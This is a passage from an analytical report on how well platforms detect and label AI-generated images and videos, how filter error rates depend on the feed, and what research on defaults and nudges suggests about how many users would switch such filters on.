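Instagram's jump is too large to be due to chance. The wider range of generators doesn't explain it either, because in September Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Instagram probably changed its detection between the two tests. The September figure is uncertain, since 14 labels out of 17 are consistent with a true rate of about 57 to 96 percent.

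Progress has been uneven. YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in the March audit, according to the IPTC, but it missed the one OpenAI video in September. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, even though they carried C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. YouTube did label a video from the generator Luma whose only sign of AI was a visible watermark, so it probably wasn't relying on metadata alone.

These uploads were easy cases because nobody had cropped the files, recorded them from a screen or passed them through another platform, and 15 of the 17 carried machine-readable signals. To see how labels work on ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by hand. Of the 141 they judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58 percent had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the image or video. A fifth of the 500 posts came from searches for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai",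 which probably raised that figure.

Labels were rarer on realistic fakes about subjects such as war, floods and elections. The researchers found 43 of these through searches that didn't mention AI, and only 14, or 33 percent, had a platform label. That figure may overestimate recall, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs of it, and so may have left out convincing fakes that the platforms had also missed. They also failed to identify five posts that carried AI labels, which suggests that platforms can sometimes detect AI-generated content that experts miss.

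Counts of visible labels may understate how much AI-generated content a filter could recognise. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data internally without displaying it. TikTok's slider could therefore act on some videos that have no visible label. Without better evidence, it is reasonable to assume that a filter on a large video platform recognises about half of AI-generated videos, with a higher share for unaltered files from major generators and a lower share for realistic fakes.

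### Human-made work with an AI label

False positives are harder to count, because auditors need items they know are human-made. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. NewsGuard (2026) found that ScamAI flagged six of them as AI-generated, ZeroGPT flagged three, and AI or Not flagged one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none. A perfect score on 15 photographs is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, since a detector with a rate of 10 percent would achieve it about one time in five.

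Metadata can cause false positives too. In 2024 a photographer used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust from a beach picture, and Instagram labelled the picture "Made with AI". PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) notes that other Photoshop tools could remove the speck without triggering the label. Instagram has since changed the label's wording, but similar complaints continue. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (September 2026), summarising a report in The Verge, describes AI labels on photos whose owners had only used the background remover in the design program Canva.

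Artists on Pinterest have complained that the platform labels work they made without AI as "AI modified". Pinterest applies the label using metadata and its own classifiers, which can flag an image that has no obvious markers. In 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*, the artist Min Zakuga described finding the label on work that was 10 to 13 years old, which predates today's image generators. Another artist, who sells hand-drawn illustrations on Etsy that she advertises as AI-free, had Pins that carried both "Hand Drawn" and "AI modified".

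Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) concedes that the classifiers "aren't perfect" and offers an appeal. The Etsy seller's appeals worked but took 24 to 48 hours, and the label then appeared on new Pins. This had happened three times. Zakuga called the process "horribly long" and said that Pinterest could still reject an artist's proof. These individual accounts do not show how often Pinterest makes such mistakes, but they do show that a successful appeal may remove the label from one picture without fixing whatever made the classifier flag it.

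If Pinterest's tuner relies on the same labels, a mislabelled artist also loses reach among users who have asked to see less AI-generated work. Those users are probably the most interested in hand-drawn pictures. The artist may not find out, since a drop in views could have many causes.

YouTube lets creators correct a video's AI label in YouTube Studio. This is faster than an appeal, but it also lets creators who want to hide their use of AI change the label. YouTube makes the label permanent only in a few cases, including videos made with its own AI tools and videos whose C2PA metadata marks them as fully AI-generated.

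### Why the error rate depends on the feed

A filter's false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags as AI-generated. It's easy to confuse this with the share of flagged items that are human-made, which also depends on how much of the content is AI-generated.

Take 1,000 items, of which 200 are AI-generated, and a filter with a recall of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent. It hides 100 of the AI-generated items and leaves the other 100 in place. It also hides 2 percent of the 800 human-made items, which is 16. With the same filter but only 20 AI-generated items, the results look quite different:

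| | 200 AI-generated items | 20 AI-generated items |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated items hidden | 100 | 10 |
| AI-generated items left in place | 100 | 10 |
| Human-made items hidden | 16 | about 20 |
| Human-made share of all hidden items | 14% | 66% |

The filter is no less accurate in the second case. It simply has far fewer AI-generated items to find, and slightly more human-made ones to get wrong. If *p* is the AI-generated share of the items, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the human-made share of what the filter hides is

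*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

If a filter catches 50 percent of AI-generated items and wrongly flags 2 percent of human-made ones, more than half of the items it flags are human-made when AI-generated items make up less than about 4 percent of the total.

Whether a filter hides mostly AI-generated or mostly human-made items can depend on the feed. If the shares of AI-generated content matched Kapwing's slop counts for TikTok's tag pages, about 3 percent of the items a filter hid on the Kids page would be human-made, compared with about 75 percent on the Fashion page. A platform could therefore justify a lower threshold for children's videos than for fashion.

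In the example with 20 AI-generated items, if recall stayed at 50 percent, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent to keep human-made items below 10 percent of those hidden. A stricter threshold would lower the false positive rate but would usually lower recall as well. Demoting flagged items rather than hiding them makes each mistake less harmful but lets more AI-generated content through.

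A viewer would barely notice losing 16 human-made items out of 800. The effect on creators depends on how the mistakes are spread among them. A false positive rate of 2 percent could mean that the filter hides one in fifty of every artist's pictures, or all the pictures of one artist in fifty. The repeated labels on Pinterest suggest that some artists are hit much harder than others.

### Work that is partly AI-made

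In the calculations so far, every item is either AI-generated or human-made. Many real items are a mix of both, but a filter with only two categories must put each in one or the other.

AI detectors can miss small edits that change what a picture appears to prove. Most of the detectors in The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) classed as real an altered image, posted by the White House, of a woman arrested in Minneapolis. Yu and colleagues also found that most detectors missed local edits, even when they correctly accepted the original photograph. The size of the AI-made part is a poor guide to whether a picture misleads, since a generated sky behind a family portrait may cover half the frame without misleading anyone.

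European Commission guidelines, which Rijsbosch and colleagues adapted for their study, count an edit as manipulation if it changes the meaning of the content. Replacing an object or changing a face counts, but cropping and colour correction don't. The researchers described the boundary as highly subjective for partly AI-made posts and for videos with several segments. Some compilations had a deepfake among other clips, so the team judged each video as a whole and gave extra weight to the opening, which people see before they scroll away. A filter that used the same method could miss a deepfake in the middle of a video.

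There is no correct answer, because people want different things from the filter. Someone worried about deception would hide the altered arrest photo and keep the portrait, while someone who wants only handmade pictures would hide both.

Users could filter fully generated and partly edited work separately only if labels distinguished the two. Pinterest puts "AI modified" on both kinds, and Instagram tells users only that a post "may have been modified with AI". C2PA manifests could supply more detail where they are preserved, since they can record individual edits. But the name of the tool would not be enough to show how much was changed, because a photographer can use Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust or to change most of the picture.

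## Why do people stay with the default?

Even a filter that catches every AI-generated post does nothing for people who leave it off. Most research on why people keep defaults comes from outside social media, chiefly from studies of organ donation and retirement saving.

### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people stay with a default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment.

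Another explanation is ease. Keeping a default takes no work, while changing it means finding the setting, understanding it and deciding what one wants. If this is right, few people would use a filter six taps deep, like TikTok's slider, and more would use it if the platform put a shortcut on the main screen. Most people would also leave an opt-out filter in the same menu on, because turning it off would take just as many taps. Chile made opting out of organ donation harder. People used to be able to tick a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

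Endorsement means that people read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. If a filter is off by default, users may infer that the platform thinks most people don't need it. Endorsement should matter less to users who distrust the platform, and it can't affect people who have never seen the setting. It may explain why someone opens the menu, looks at the slider and leaves it unchanged.

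Endowment means that people judge alternatives against what they already have. They tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. A user who turns the filter on loses some videos, perhaps including a few human-made ones, while a user who turns it off loses a cleaner feed. The same person could therefore prefer either setting, depending on which came first. The preference for the current setting should also grow as people get used to their feed.

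None of the three explanations fully covers people who don't know the setting exists. Many YouTube users, for example, didn't know about the "Not interested" button.

### Organ donation

In the best-known study of defaults, published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42 percent agreed to donate. A second group read that residents were donors unless they declined, and 82 percent remained donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 percent agreed to donate. Everyone could change their status with one click, so physical effort can hardly explain the gap.

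The third group is an example of active choice. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the opt-out group, so the opt-in default had lowered consent while the opt-out default had barely raised it. But if most people would refuse when asked directly, the opt-out default would distort consent instead. A platform could find out which case applies to an AI filter by asking a sample of users with nothing preselected.

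Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four with opt-in systems, the share of people who had agreed to donate their organs ranged from 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries on their chart, it ranged from 86 percent in Sweden to almost 100 percent in Austria. The Netherlands, with a population of 15.8 million, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate didn't change.

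These national figures count everyone who did nothing in an opt-out country as a donor. They are good evidence that few people act, but they don't reliably indicate how many want to donate. The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After allowing for transplant facilities, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 14.1 donors per million people with an opt-in system and 16.4 with an opt-out one, an increase of 16 percent. Even a willing donor's organs may not be used, because relatives can object or no patient may match. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats the default as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals that collect and transplant organs.

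An AI filter could show the same gap between settings and results. Even if nearly everyone had it on, its effect would be limited if it missed much of the AI-generated content or if the feed didn't respond to the setting.

### Retirement saving

The other founding study, *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), involved real money. It followed employees of a large American health care and insurance company that offered a 401(k), a retirement account that workers pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund.

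Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the first group and 86 percent in the second. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time as the change, but a separate comparison suggested that this made almost no difference.

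Participation also became more even across pay groups, ranging from 80 to 95 percent under automatic enrolment, compared with 13 to 68 percent before. The default therefore made the most difference to the groups that had been least likely to sign up. If AI filters work the same way, an opt-out filter would mainly add people who would never have looked for the setting.

Some employees who would have joined anyway, at a higher rate, stayed at the default contribution of 3 percent of pay. About three quarters of the automatically enrolled participants contributed exactly that much, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants had chosen. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent. Participation more than doubled, but average saving across all employees, counting non-participants as zero, grew by only about two fifths, from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay.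 Similarly, if a platform switched on a mild AI filter for everyone, some users who would have picked the strongest level might never change the setting.

Madrian and Shea concluded that employees stayed with the default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice from the company, and both probably contributed.

Later research found smaller effects on saving. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) concluded that higher participation and the low default contribution roughly cancelled out on average, although saving rose among people who would have saved least. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.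 A projection like those in early research, based on the first year of contributions, suggested that these policies would raise saving by 2.6 percent of income. Including what happened later reduced the estimate to 0.6 percent.

Part of that drop is specific to pensions. Many employees changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42 percent of their balances. But the effect of the defaults also weakened over time, as employees who had not been automatically enrolled joined or raised their contributions, which closed much of the gap. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 55 percent in the second month to about 80 percent by the twentieth. Employees were even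 less likely to stay with automatic contribution increases. Across 21 pension plans, only 43 percent accepted the first increase, and 29 percent accepted the third.

Users might be slower to turn on an opt-in AI filter than employees are to join an opt-in pension plan. An employee sees a payslip every month and may lose an employer's contribution by not joining. A TikTok user's only reminder of the slider is perhaps an irritating video. But each rise in pension contributions cuts take-home pay, which gives people a reason to refuse it. Most users would notice no comparable loss from an opt-out filter, so fewer of them may turn it off.

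### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. More than half of them were in one trial with a German energy supplier. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It lets researchers combine studies that measured different things, such as dollars saved and hours worked. If individual amounts follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 means that the average person under the opt-out default ranks above about 75 percent of people under the opt-in default.

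A yes-or-no choice needs a different calculation. Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine transformation, which in its usual form is

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the share of people who end up with the option under the opt-out default and *p*₂ is the share under the opt-in default. The same *d* then stands for a different number of percentage points depending on where the opt-in share starts:

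| Share with the option under opt-in | Share under opt-out if *d* = 0.68 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 17 points |
| 5% | 29% | 24 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |

In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out default raised the share of people who picked an option by an average of 27 percentage points. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers' popular summary in Behavioral Scientist, describes the preselected option as chosen "27 percent more often", which sounds like a much smaller effect. If 40 percent of people pick something under opt-in, a 27 percent increase would bring that to about 51 percent, while a 27-point increase would bring it to 67 percent.

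The table probably understates how much the default would matter for AI filters. If 5 percent of users turned on an opt-in filter, the second row implies that 29 percent would have it on under an opt-out default. For that to happen, 71 percent of users would have to open the menu and turn it off, which is hard to believe when only 5 percent had opened it to turn the filter on. Many of the studies put the question directly in front of people, so those who disagreed with the default could easily say so. The organ donation registers are probably a better guide to a hidden setting, and the gap between opt-in and opt-out was much wider there.

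Effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, two showed one in the opposite direction, and ten showed no significant effect. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes one reversal, in which parents decided whether their sons should have a vaccine against the human papillomavirus. Acceptance was 75 percent when parents had to opt in and 52 percent when they had to opt out.

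Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better in decisions about buying products or services, with weaker evidence that they worked less well in environmental decisions. To test the three mechanisms, the team had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or endowment, but the ratings for ease were unrelated to the size of the effect.

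That last result is weak evidence against the effort explanation. The coders judged from descriptions, and the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch. Few required anything like Chile's notarised statement or involved a setting that people must first discover. All the factors together also left most of the variation unexplained.

The meta-analysis is also limited as a guide to filters because it compared opt-out with opt-in and left out any results for active choice. The 27-point difference could therefore arise because opt-in defaults lower uptake compared with active choice, because opt-out defaults raise it, or both.

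### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Other nudges include reminders, simpler letters and messages about what the neighbours do. Much of the dispute over whether nudges work at all has little to do with defaults.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. It noted moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than those without. Critics thought the bias was severe. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged over several statistical models of publication bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022)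 also found signs that low and negative results were missing from the data.

Maier and colleagues reported separate results for three kinds of nudge. For nudges that provide information and those that help people follow through on a decision, the evidence pointed to an average effect of about zero. Defaults belong to the third kind, which changes the structure of a choice. The estimate for this group was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. This group also includes nudges that are not defaults, so these figures are only indirect evidence about defaults.

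Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title. This exception isn't independent support, because it rests on citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and Goldstein, of the organ donation study, co-wrote the 2022 paper.

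| Analysis | What it covers | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Nudges in general | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges in general, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Structural nudges, including defaults, corrected | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Nudges in general, corrected in three ways | −0.01 to 0.08 |

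The estimate of 0.68 has no comparable correction. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias using trim and fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing by assuming that results should scatter evenly around the average. The missing studies appeared to be ones with larger effects, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to nudges in general, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.08. This is some evidence that research on defaults is less affected by publication bias, but such checks are unreliable when effects vary as much as they do here. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a separate estimate of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 effects. Its confidence interval, from 0.17 to 1.00, excludes zero but not a fairly small effect.

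The near-zero average for nudges in general is open to question. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. Since 91 percent of the published effects are positive, a symmetrical spread around zero implies many unpublished negative ones. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The article estimates an average *d* of 0.37 for the positive results alone. But any set of varied effects will have a positive average if the negative ones are left out, so a platform can't use this number to predict whether a particular nudge will work.

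Replication Index also shows how *d* can be misleadingly large. The largest effect in the data, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria study in which people ate more when portions were bigger. Most diners finished the dish, so the amount they ate varied little, and dividing by that small variation produced a large *d*. For calories in the whole meal, the same study gives a *d* of about 0.80.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with trials run by two "nudge units" that work with American government agencies. The journal trials raised the share of people taking the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. The units had mostly changed letters, emails and similar messages, so their smaller effect is a good reason to doubt that a pop-up recommending an AI filter would do much, but it gives little reason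 to doubt the effect of turning the filter on by default.

Madrian and Shea found a difference of 49 percentage points in a real company's records, so the case for strong defaults doesn't depend on any of these averages. Choi and colleagues also studied defaults and reported smaller long-run figures, but they measured how much money people accumulated, which depends on much more than whether people kept the setting.

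### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues suspected that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. They ran four experiments in which participants who had earned an extra ten cents decided whether to give it to charity. The default was to donate the money for some participants and to keep it for others.

The first experiment, with 122 people, set no time limit. Half of the participants donated under the opt-out default and 48 percent under the opt-in default, so the default made no overall difference. But donations were more common under the opt-out default among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds, and less common among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. Fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the next three experiments randomly assigned people to decide within two seconds or take as long as they liked.

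In the second experiment, with two seconds to decide, 73 percent donated under the opt-out default and 31 percent under the opt-in one. With unlimited time, the figures were 50 and 57 percent, not a significant difference. In the fourth and largest experiment, on a representative sample of 637 Americans, 66 percent of those with unlimited time donated under opt-out and 64 percent under opt-in, again not a significant difference.

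White and colleagues then pooled these results with their pilot studies, for a total of 2,359 people. With two seconds to decide, 78 percent donated under the opt-out default and 33 percent under the opt-in default. With more time, 61 and 51 percent did. By the arcsine formula, the effect size *d* falls from about 0.94 to 0.20. The remaining ten-point gap was still statistically significant in the pooled data.

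Two earlier studies, one about light bulbs and one about hotel amenities, had found that time made no difference. The fastest participants in the light bulb study took around 20 seconds, and both groups in the hotel study took close to five minutes. White and colleagues argue that nobody in either study had to decide fast enough for the effect to appear. Even in their own "longer" condition, people in the second and third experiments had unlimited time but took only about six seconds on average.

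Their experiments also can't fully separate people who went along with the default from people who never got to answer, because participants in the two-second condition got the default if they did nothing before the page moved on. In the third experiment, people with two seconds used almost exactly two seconds on average, which suggests that many of them ran out of time. In the fourth, the default had a larger effect on people who didn't know about the limit (65 points) than on people who did (46 points). This fits the same explanation, since people who don't know about a deadline are more likely to miss it. However, participants did not report feeling short of time, and White and colleagues think that those who knew about the limit were correcting for the default's influence.

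### What someone scrolling a feed is doing

A person scrolling a feed can open the settings menu at any time and take as long as they need, unlike someone in the two-second condition. The two situations may seem similar because the person scrolling decides about each video within moments and isn't weighing up their settings.

TikTok users fit neither condition well, because nobody has asked them anything. White and colleagues' participants read about the choice beforehand and had to write down how the default worked. In the first experiment, 96 percent got it right. Many TikTok users have probably never heard of the slider. Their situation is closest to that of the participants who ran out of time, since they get the default without having decided on it.

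Extra time can weaken a default only if people spend some of it on the decision, so the weak effects found with unlimited time don't imply that a hidden default will be weak. The employees Madrian and Shea studied had months to opt out, and most stayed in. White and colleagues themselves list that study as one where the default worked even though people had a long time to decide.

The unlimited condition is a better model for someone who has gone looking for the filter. That person already has a view, and the slider's starting position will probably have little influence on it. A pop-up in the middle of a feed is closer to the two-second condition. Many people will dismiss it to get back to their videos, and they will get whatever setting applies after a dismissal. A platform that wants people to choose actively would have to make them answer before they go on, and even then some would press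 the nearest button. The wording matters too, since a company that dislikes a default can often persuade people to change it.

How much people care should matter too. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, though they had no data to test this. In Behavioral Scientist, they give the example of search engines, which few people care about deeply, so the preset one is hard to replace. Opinions on AI-generated content are more divided. An artist who can't stand it may search through several menus for the slider, and a fan of AI history videos would soon turn off a filter that was on by default. Someone who finds AI-generated content only mildly annoying will probably keep the default.

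## How many people change a setting when they can?

In surveys, a large minority of people say they want to filter out AI-generated content, but measured use of comparable settings is usually below 5 percent. Either most people don't mind the content much, or most never come across the setting.

### What people say they want

The most direct survey figure comes from music. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Of the 6,791 who used music streaming, 45 percent said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music (Deezer, 2025). Sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. A bigger problem is that saying yes in a survey takes no effort, and some respondents may never have thought of a filter before they were asked.

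Many of them seem to have had only a weak preference. In the same group, 40 percent said they would skip AI-generated music without listening, and 66 percent said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Those shares add up to 106 percent, so at least 6 percent of streaming users said both.

Most also had, or thought they had, little experience of what they were judging. Some 58 percent believed their service had never recommended AI-generated music to them, and another 25 percent weren't sure. The 58 percent may well have been wrong, since 97 percent of all respondents failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If failing means getting at least one of the three songs wrong, a person tossing a coin for each song would fail only 87.5 percent of the time. Someone who can't hear the difference has little reason to look for a filter, even if they would say they wanted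 one if asked.

According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer cited the 45 percent as evidence of demand when it announced an on/off toggle that removes AI-generated tracks from search results. Deezer promised to release the toggle before the end of 2026. Its uptake could show how many of the 45 percent act on their stated preference. The comparison would be imperfect because Deezer already keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so the toggle has less to remove than a filter on a video feed would.

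### What people turn on

Firefox users reacted angrily when Mozilla's incoming chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked about bringing AI into the browser, and Mozilla quickly released a switch that turns off some or all of its AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "almost nobody used it." In the months after the launch, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features close to generative AI than ones such as translation.

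Firefox users may change settings more readily than most people, since many have already replaced the browser that came with their computer. But the switch controls AI tools, not AI-generated content. People can usually ignore an AI tool they dislike in the browser, but by the time they decide to skip an AI video in a feed, they have already seen it. The Firefox figures may therefore understate the demand for a content filter. Enzor-DeMeo also warns against reading the figures as a sign that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59 percent of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But distrusting the companies isn't necessarily a reason to switch off a translation tool.

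The best figures for social media come from lawsuits that US states, school districts and families have brought against Meta, TikTok and other companies over harm to minors. The court files contain internal data that the companies had not published. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared these files with the companies' public risk reports. Most of the tools covered limit time in the app rather than filter content, but they are in the same kind of menu and are mostly off by default.

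From January 2024 to January 2025, about 1.5 percent of TikTok users had screen-time breaks turned on, and 0.7 to 1.8 percent had sleep reminders on. The daily screen-time reminder, which TikTok turned on by default in 2023, was on for 77 to 91 percent. On Instagram, 0.4 percent of teenagers turned on the opt-in "Take a Break" feature. Meta had predicted before the launch that 99 percent would not use it.

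TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) says that 4.2 million EU users filtered words or hashtags out of their main feed in the second half of 2025. That is about 2.4 percent of the 178 million monthly users TikTok reports in the EU. The true share is probably a little lower, because more people use the app over six months than in any one month. Users could filter any word they liked, so only some of them will have had AI in mind.

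| Control | Starting position | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time reminder | On | 77–91% |
| TikTok keyword filter, EU | Off | about 2.4% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Off | about 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Off | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram "Take a Break", teenagers | Off | 0.4% |
| Firefox, particular AI features turned off | AI available | 3% |
| Firefox, all AI turned off | AI available | about 1% |

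The court figures need some caution because most come from experts the plaintiffs hired, and the companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. The daily reminder is also a different tool from the breaks and the sleep reminders, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of the default. Even a tool that is on for nearly everyone may do little. In TikTok's tests, its screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, while the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day in the app.

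Figures for the "Not interested" button are harder to interpret. TikTok reports 61.2 million for the EU over the same six months. The table heading calls this a number of users, which would be about a third of TikTok's users there, but the accompanying note calls it a number of clicks, which would be about one click for every three users. For Instagram's "Not Interested" feature, Chapman and Steinberg give 0.029 percent of users between November 2023 and April 2024. This figure is so low that it may cover only one version of the feature, or a typical day instead of the whole period. If TikTok's number does count clicks, few people on either app seem to press the button regularly.

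TikTok's table has no column for Manage Topics, the page that contains the AI slider. It does list 3.2 million resets of the whole feed, so at most 1.8 percent of monthly users reset theirs. There seems to be no public uptake figure for the slider or for Pinterest's tuner, which is in the recommendation settings, according to Social Media Today. Based on the other opt-in tools, a reasonable guess for both is 1 to 3 percent. Strong feelings about AI-generated content could raise uptake, but users also have to know that a page of topics contains a setting for AI.

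### Feeds without personalisation

According to the European Commission, very large platforms in the EU must let users turn off personalised content. Figures on how many users do so are scarce, and the way some platforms built the option would distort them, so the rule is not a good test of how many people change their feed when they have a legal right to.

TikTok users can switch off "Personalised feeds" under "Content preferences" in the settings, according to *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* by Sitra, a Finnish public fund. Sitra gives LinkedIn five out of five for usability because users can change the feed for one visit from the top of the page, or permanently in the settings.

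Meta made the choice harder to keep. In a complaint about Facebook and Instagram, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other organisations argued that the option was counter-intuitive to choose and that users could not set it as their default. Dutch judges later ordered Meta to remember a user's choice after the app closes. They held that having to choose again each time the app opens leads to "choice fatigue" (quoted in DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026).

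When a setting keeps reverting to the default, low use is very weak evidence of how many people want it. Suppose someone opens Instagram ten times in a day and picks the non-personalised feed only the first time. A count of sessions would put that person's use at 10 percent, although they may have wanted that feed all day and grown tired of selecting it.

High use of TikTok's non-personalised feed would be weak evidence about AI-generated content. That feed shows popular videos, much like the new-account feed in which Kapwing found a lot of slop, so someone who turned personalisation off to avoid AI videos might see more of them.

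### Two readings of low uptake

If 2 percent of people turn on a filter, a platform can say that the other 98 percent don't mind AI-generated content. A critic can reply that most of them never met the choice. The usual evidence fits both readings, because people who don't care and people who don't know behave alike as long as nobody asks them:

| Situation | If people don't mind | If people never meet the choice |
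|---|---|---|
| Filter off, setting buried in a menu | Few turn it on | Few turn it on |
| Filter on, setting buried in a menu | Most leave it on | Most leave it on |
| Everyone has to choose | Few pick the filter | Many pick the filter |

TikTok's daily reminder belongs in the second row, so the fact that 77 to 91 percent of users had it on doesn't show that they wanted it. Likewise, the 1.5 percent figure for breaks doesn't show that the other users had decided against them. Such figures can distinguish users who prefer a setting from those who just left it unchanged only when everyone has to make an active choice.

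Awareness figures give a partial answer. According to documents that Chapman and Steinberg describe, 37 percent of TikTok users knew that its screen-time tools existed. Many YouTube users did not know about its "Not interested" button. So the critic is right that many people never learn they have a choice.

Not knowing about the tools can't fully explain the low uptake, though. Even if every TikTok user who had turned breaks on was among the 37 percent who knew about the tools, they would make up only about 4 percent of that group. If everyone else learned about the tools and turned breaks on at the same rate, uptake would rise from 1.5 to about 4 percent.

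Some of those people didn't want the tool. Across internal surveys, between 20 and 59 percent of users said they wanted more ways to manage their screen time. If wanting such tools and knowing about them are unrelated, between 7 and 22 percent of users both knew about them and wanted them. The 1.5 percent who had turned on breaks would then be between a fifth and a fifteenth of that group. This calculation is rough, since the surveys may have covered different users at different times, but it suggests that a large group of users know about the tools and want them, yet haven't turned them on. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to adjust the settings.

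TikTok had a reason not to make limiting screen time easier. Chapman and Steinberg quote internal messages in which the company's leadership accepted screen-time tools for minors and heavy users as long as they cut time in the app by no more than 5 percent. An AI filter wouldn't necessarily reduce viewing time, so companies may not have the same reason to resist it.

Low use can also mean that people tried a control and gave up. Kaplan, whose team tested TikTok's "Not interested" button, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that users may find their feed still dominated by content they had rejected. People who have had that experience with a button may not try a slider.

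### When apps had to ask

Apple made a change similar to the third row of the table on a very large scale. iPhones used to have a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking", which people had to find for themselves. Since 2021, apps have had to show a prompt requesting permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, and the user has to allow or refuse before going on. This is a natural experiment, meaning researchers can learn from the change even though nobody made it for research.

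The early figures for refusal vary widely. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cites Facebook's own figures, suggesting that 80 percent of its users would refuse. The reference list of *Before and after GDPR* (2021) includes an article by AppsFlyer, a company that measures app advertising, whose headline put early acceptance at "at least 41%", which would mean at most 59 percent refused. People may trust a weather app or a game more than Facebook. A count of prompts can also differ from a count of people, since one person answers for many apps.

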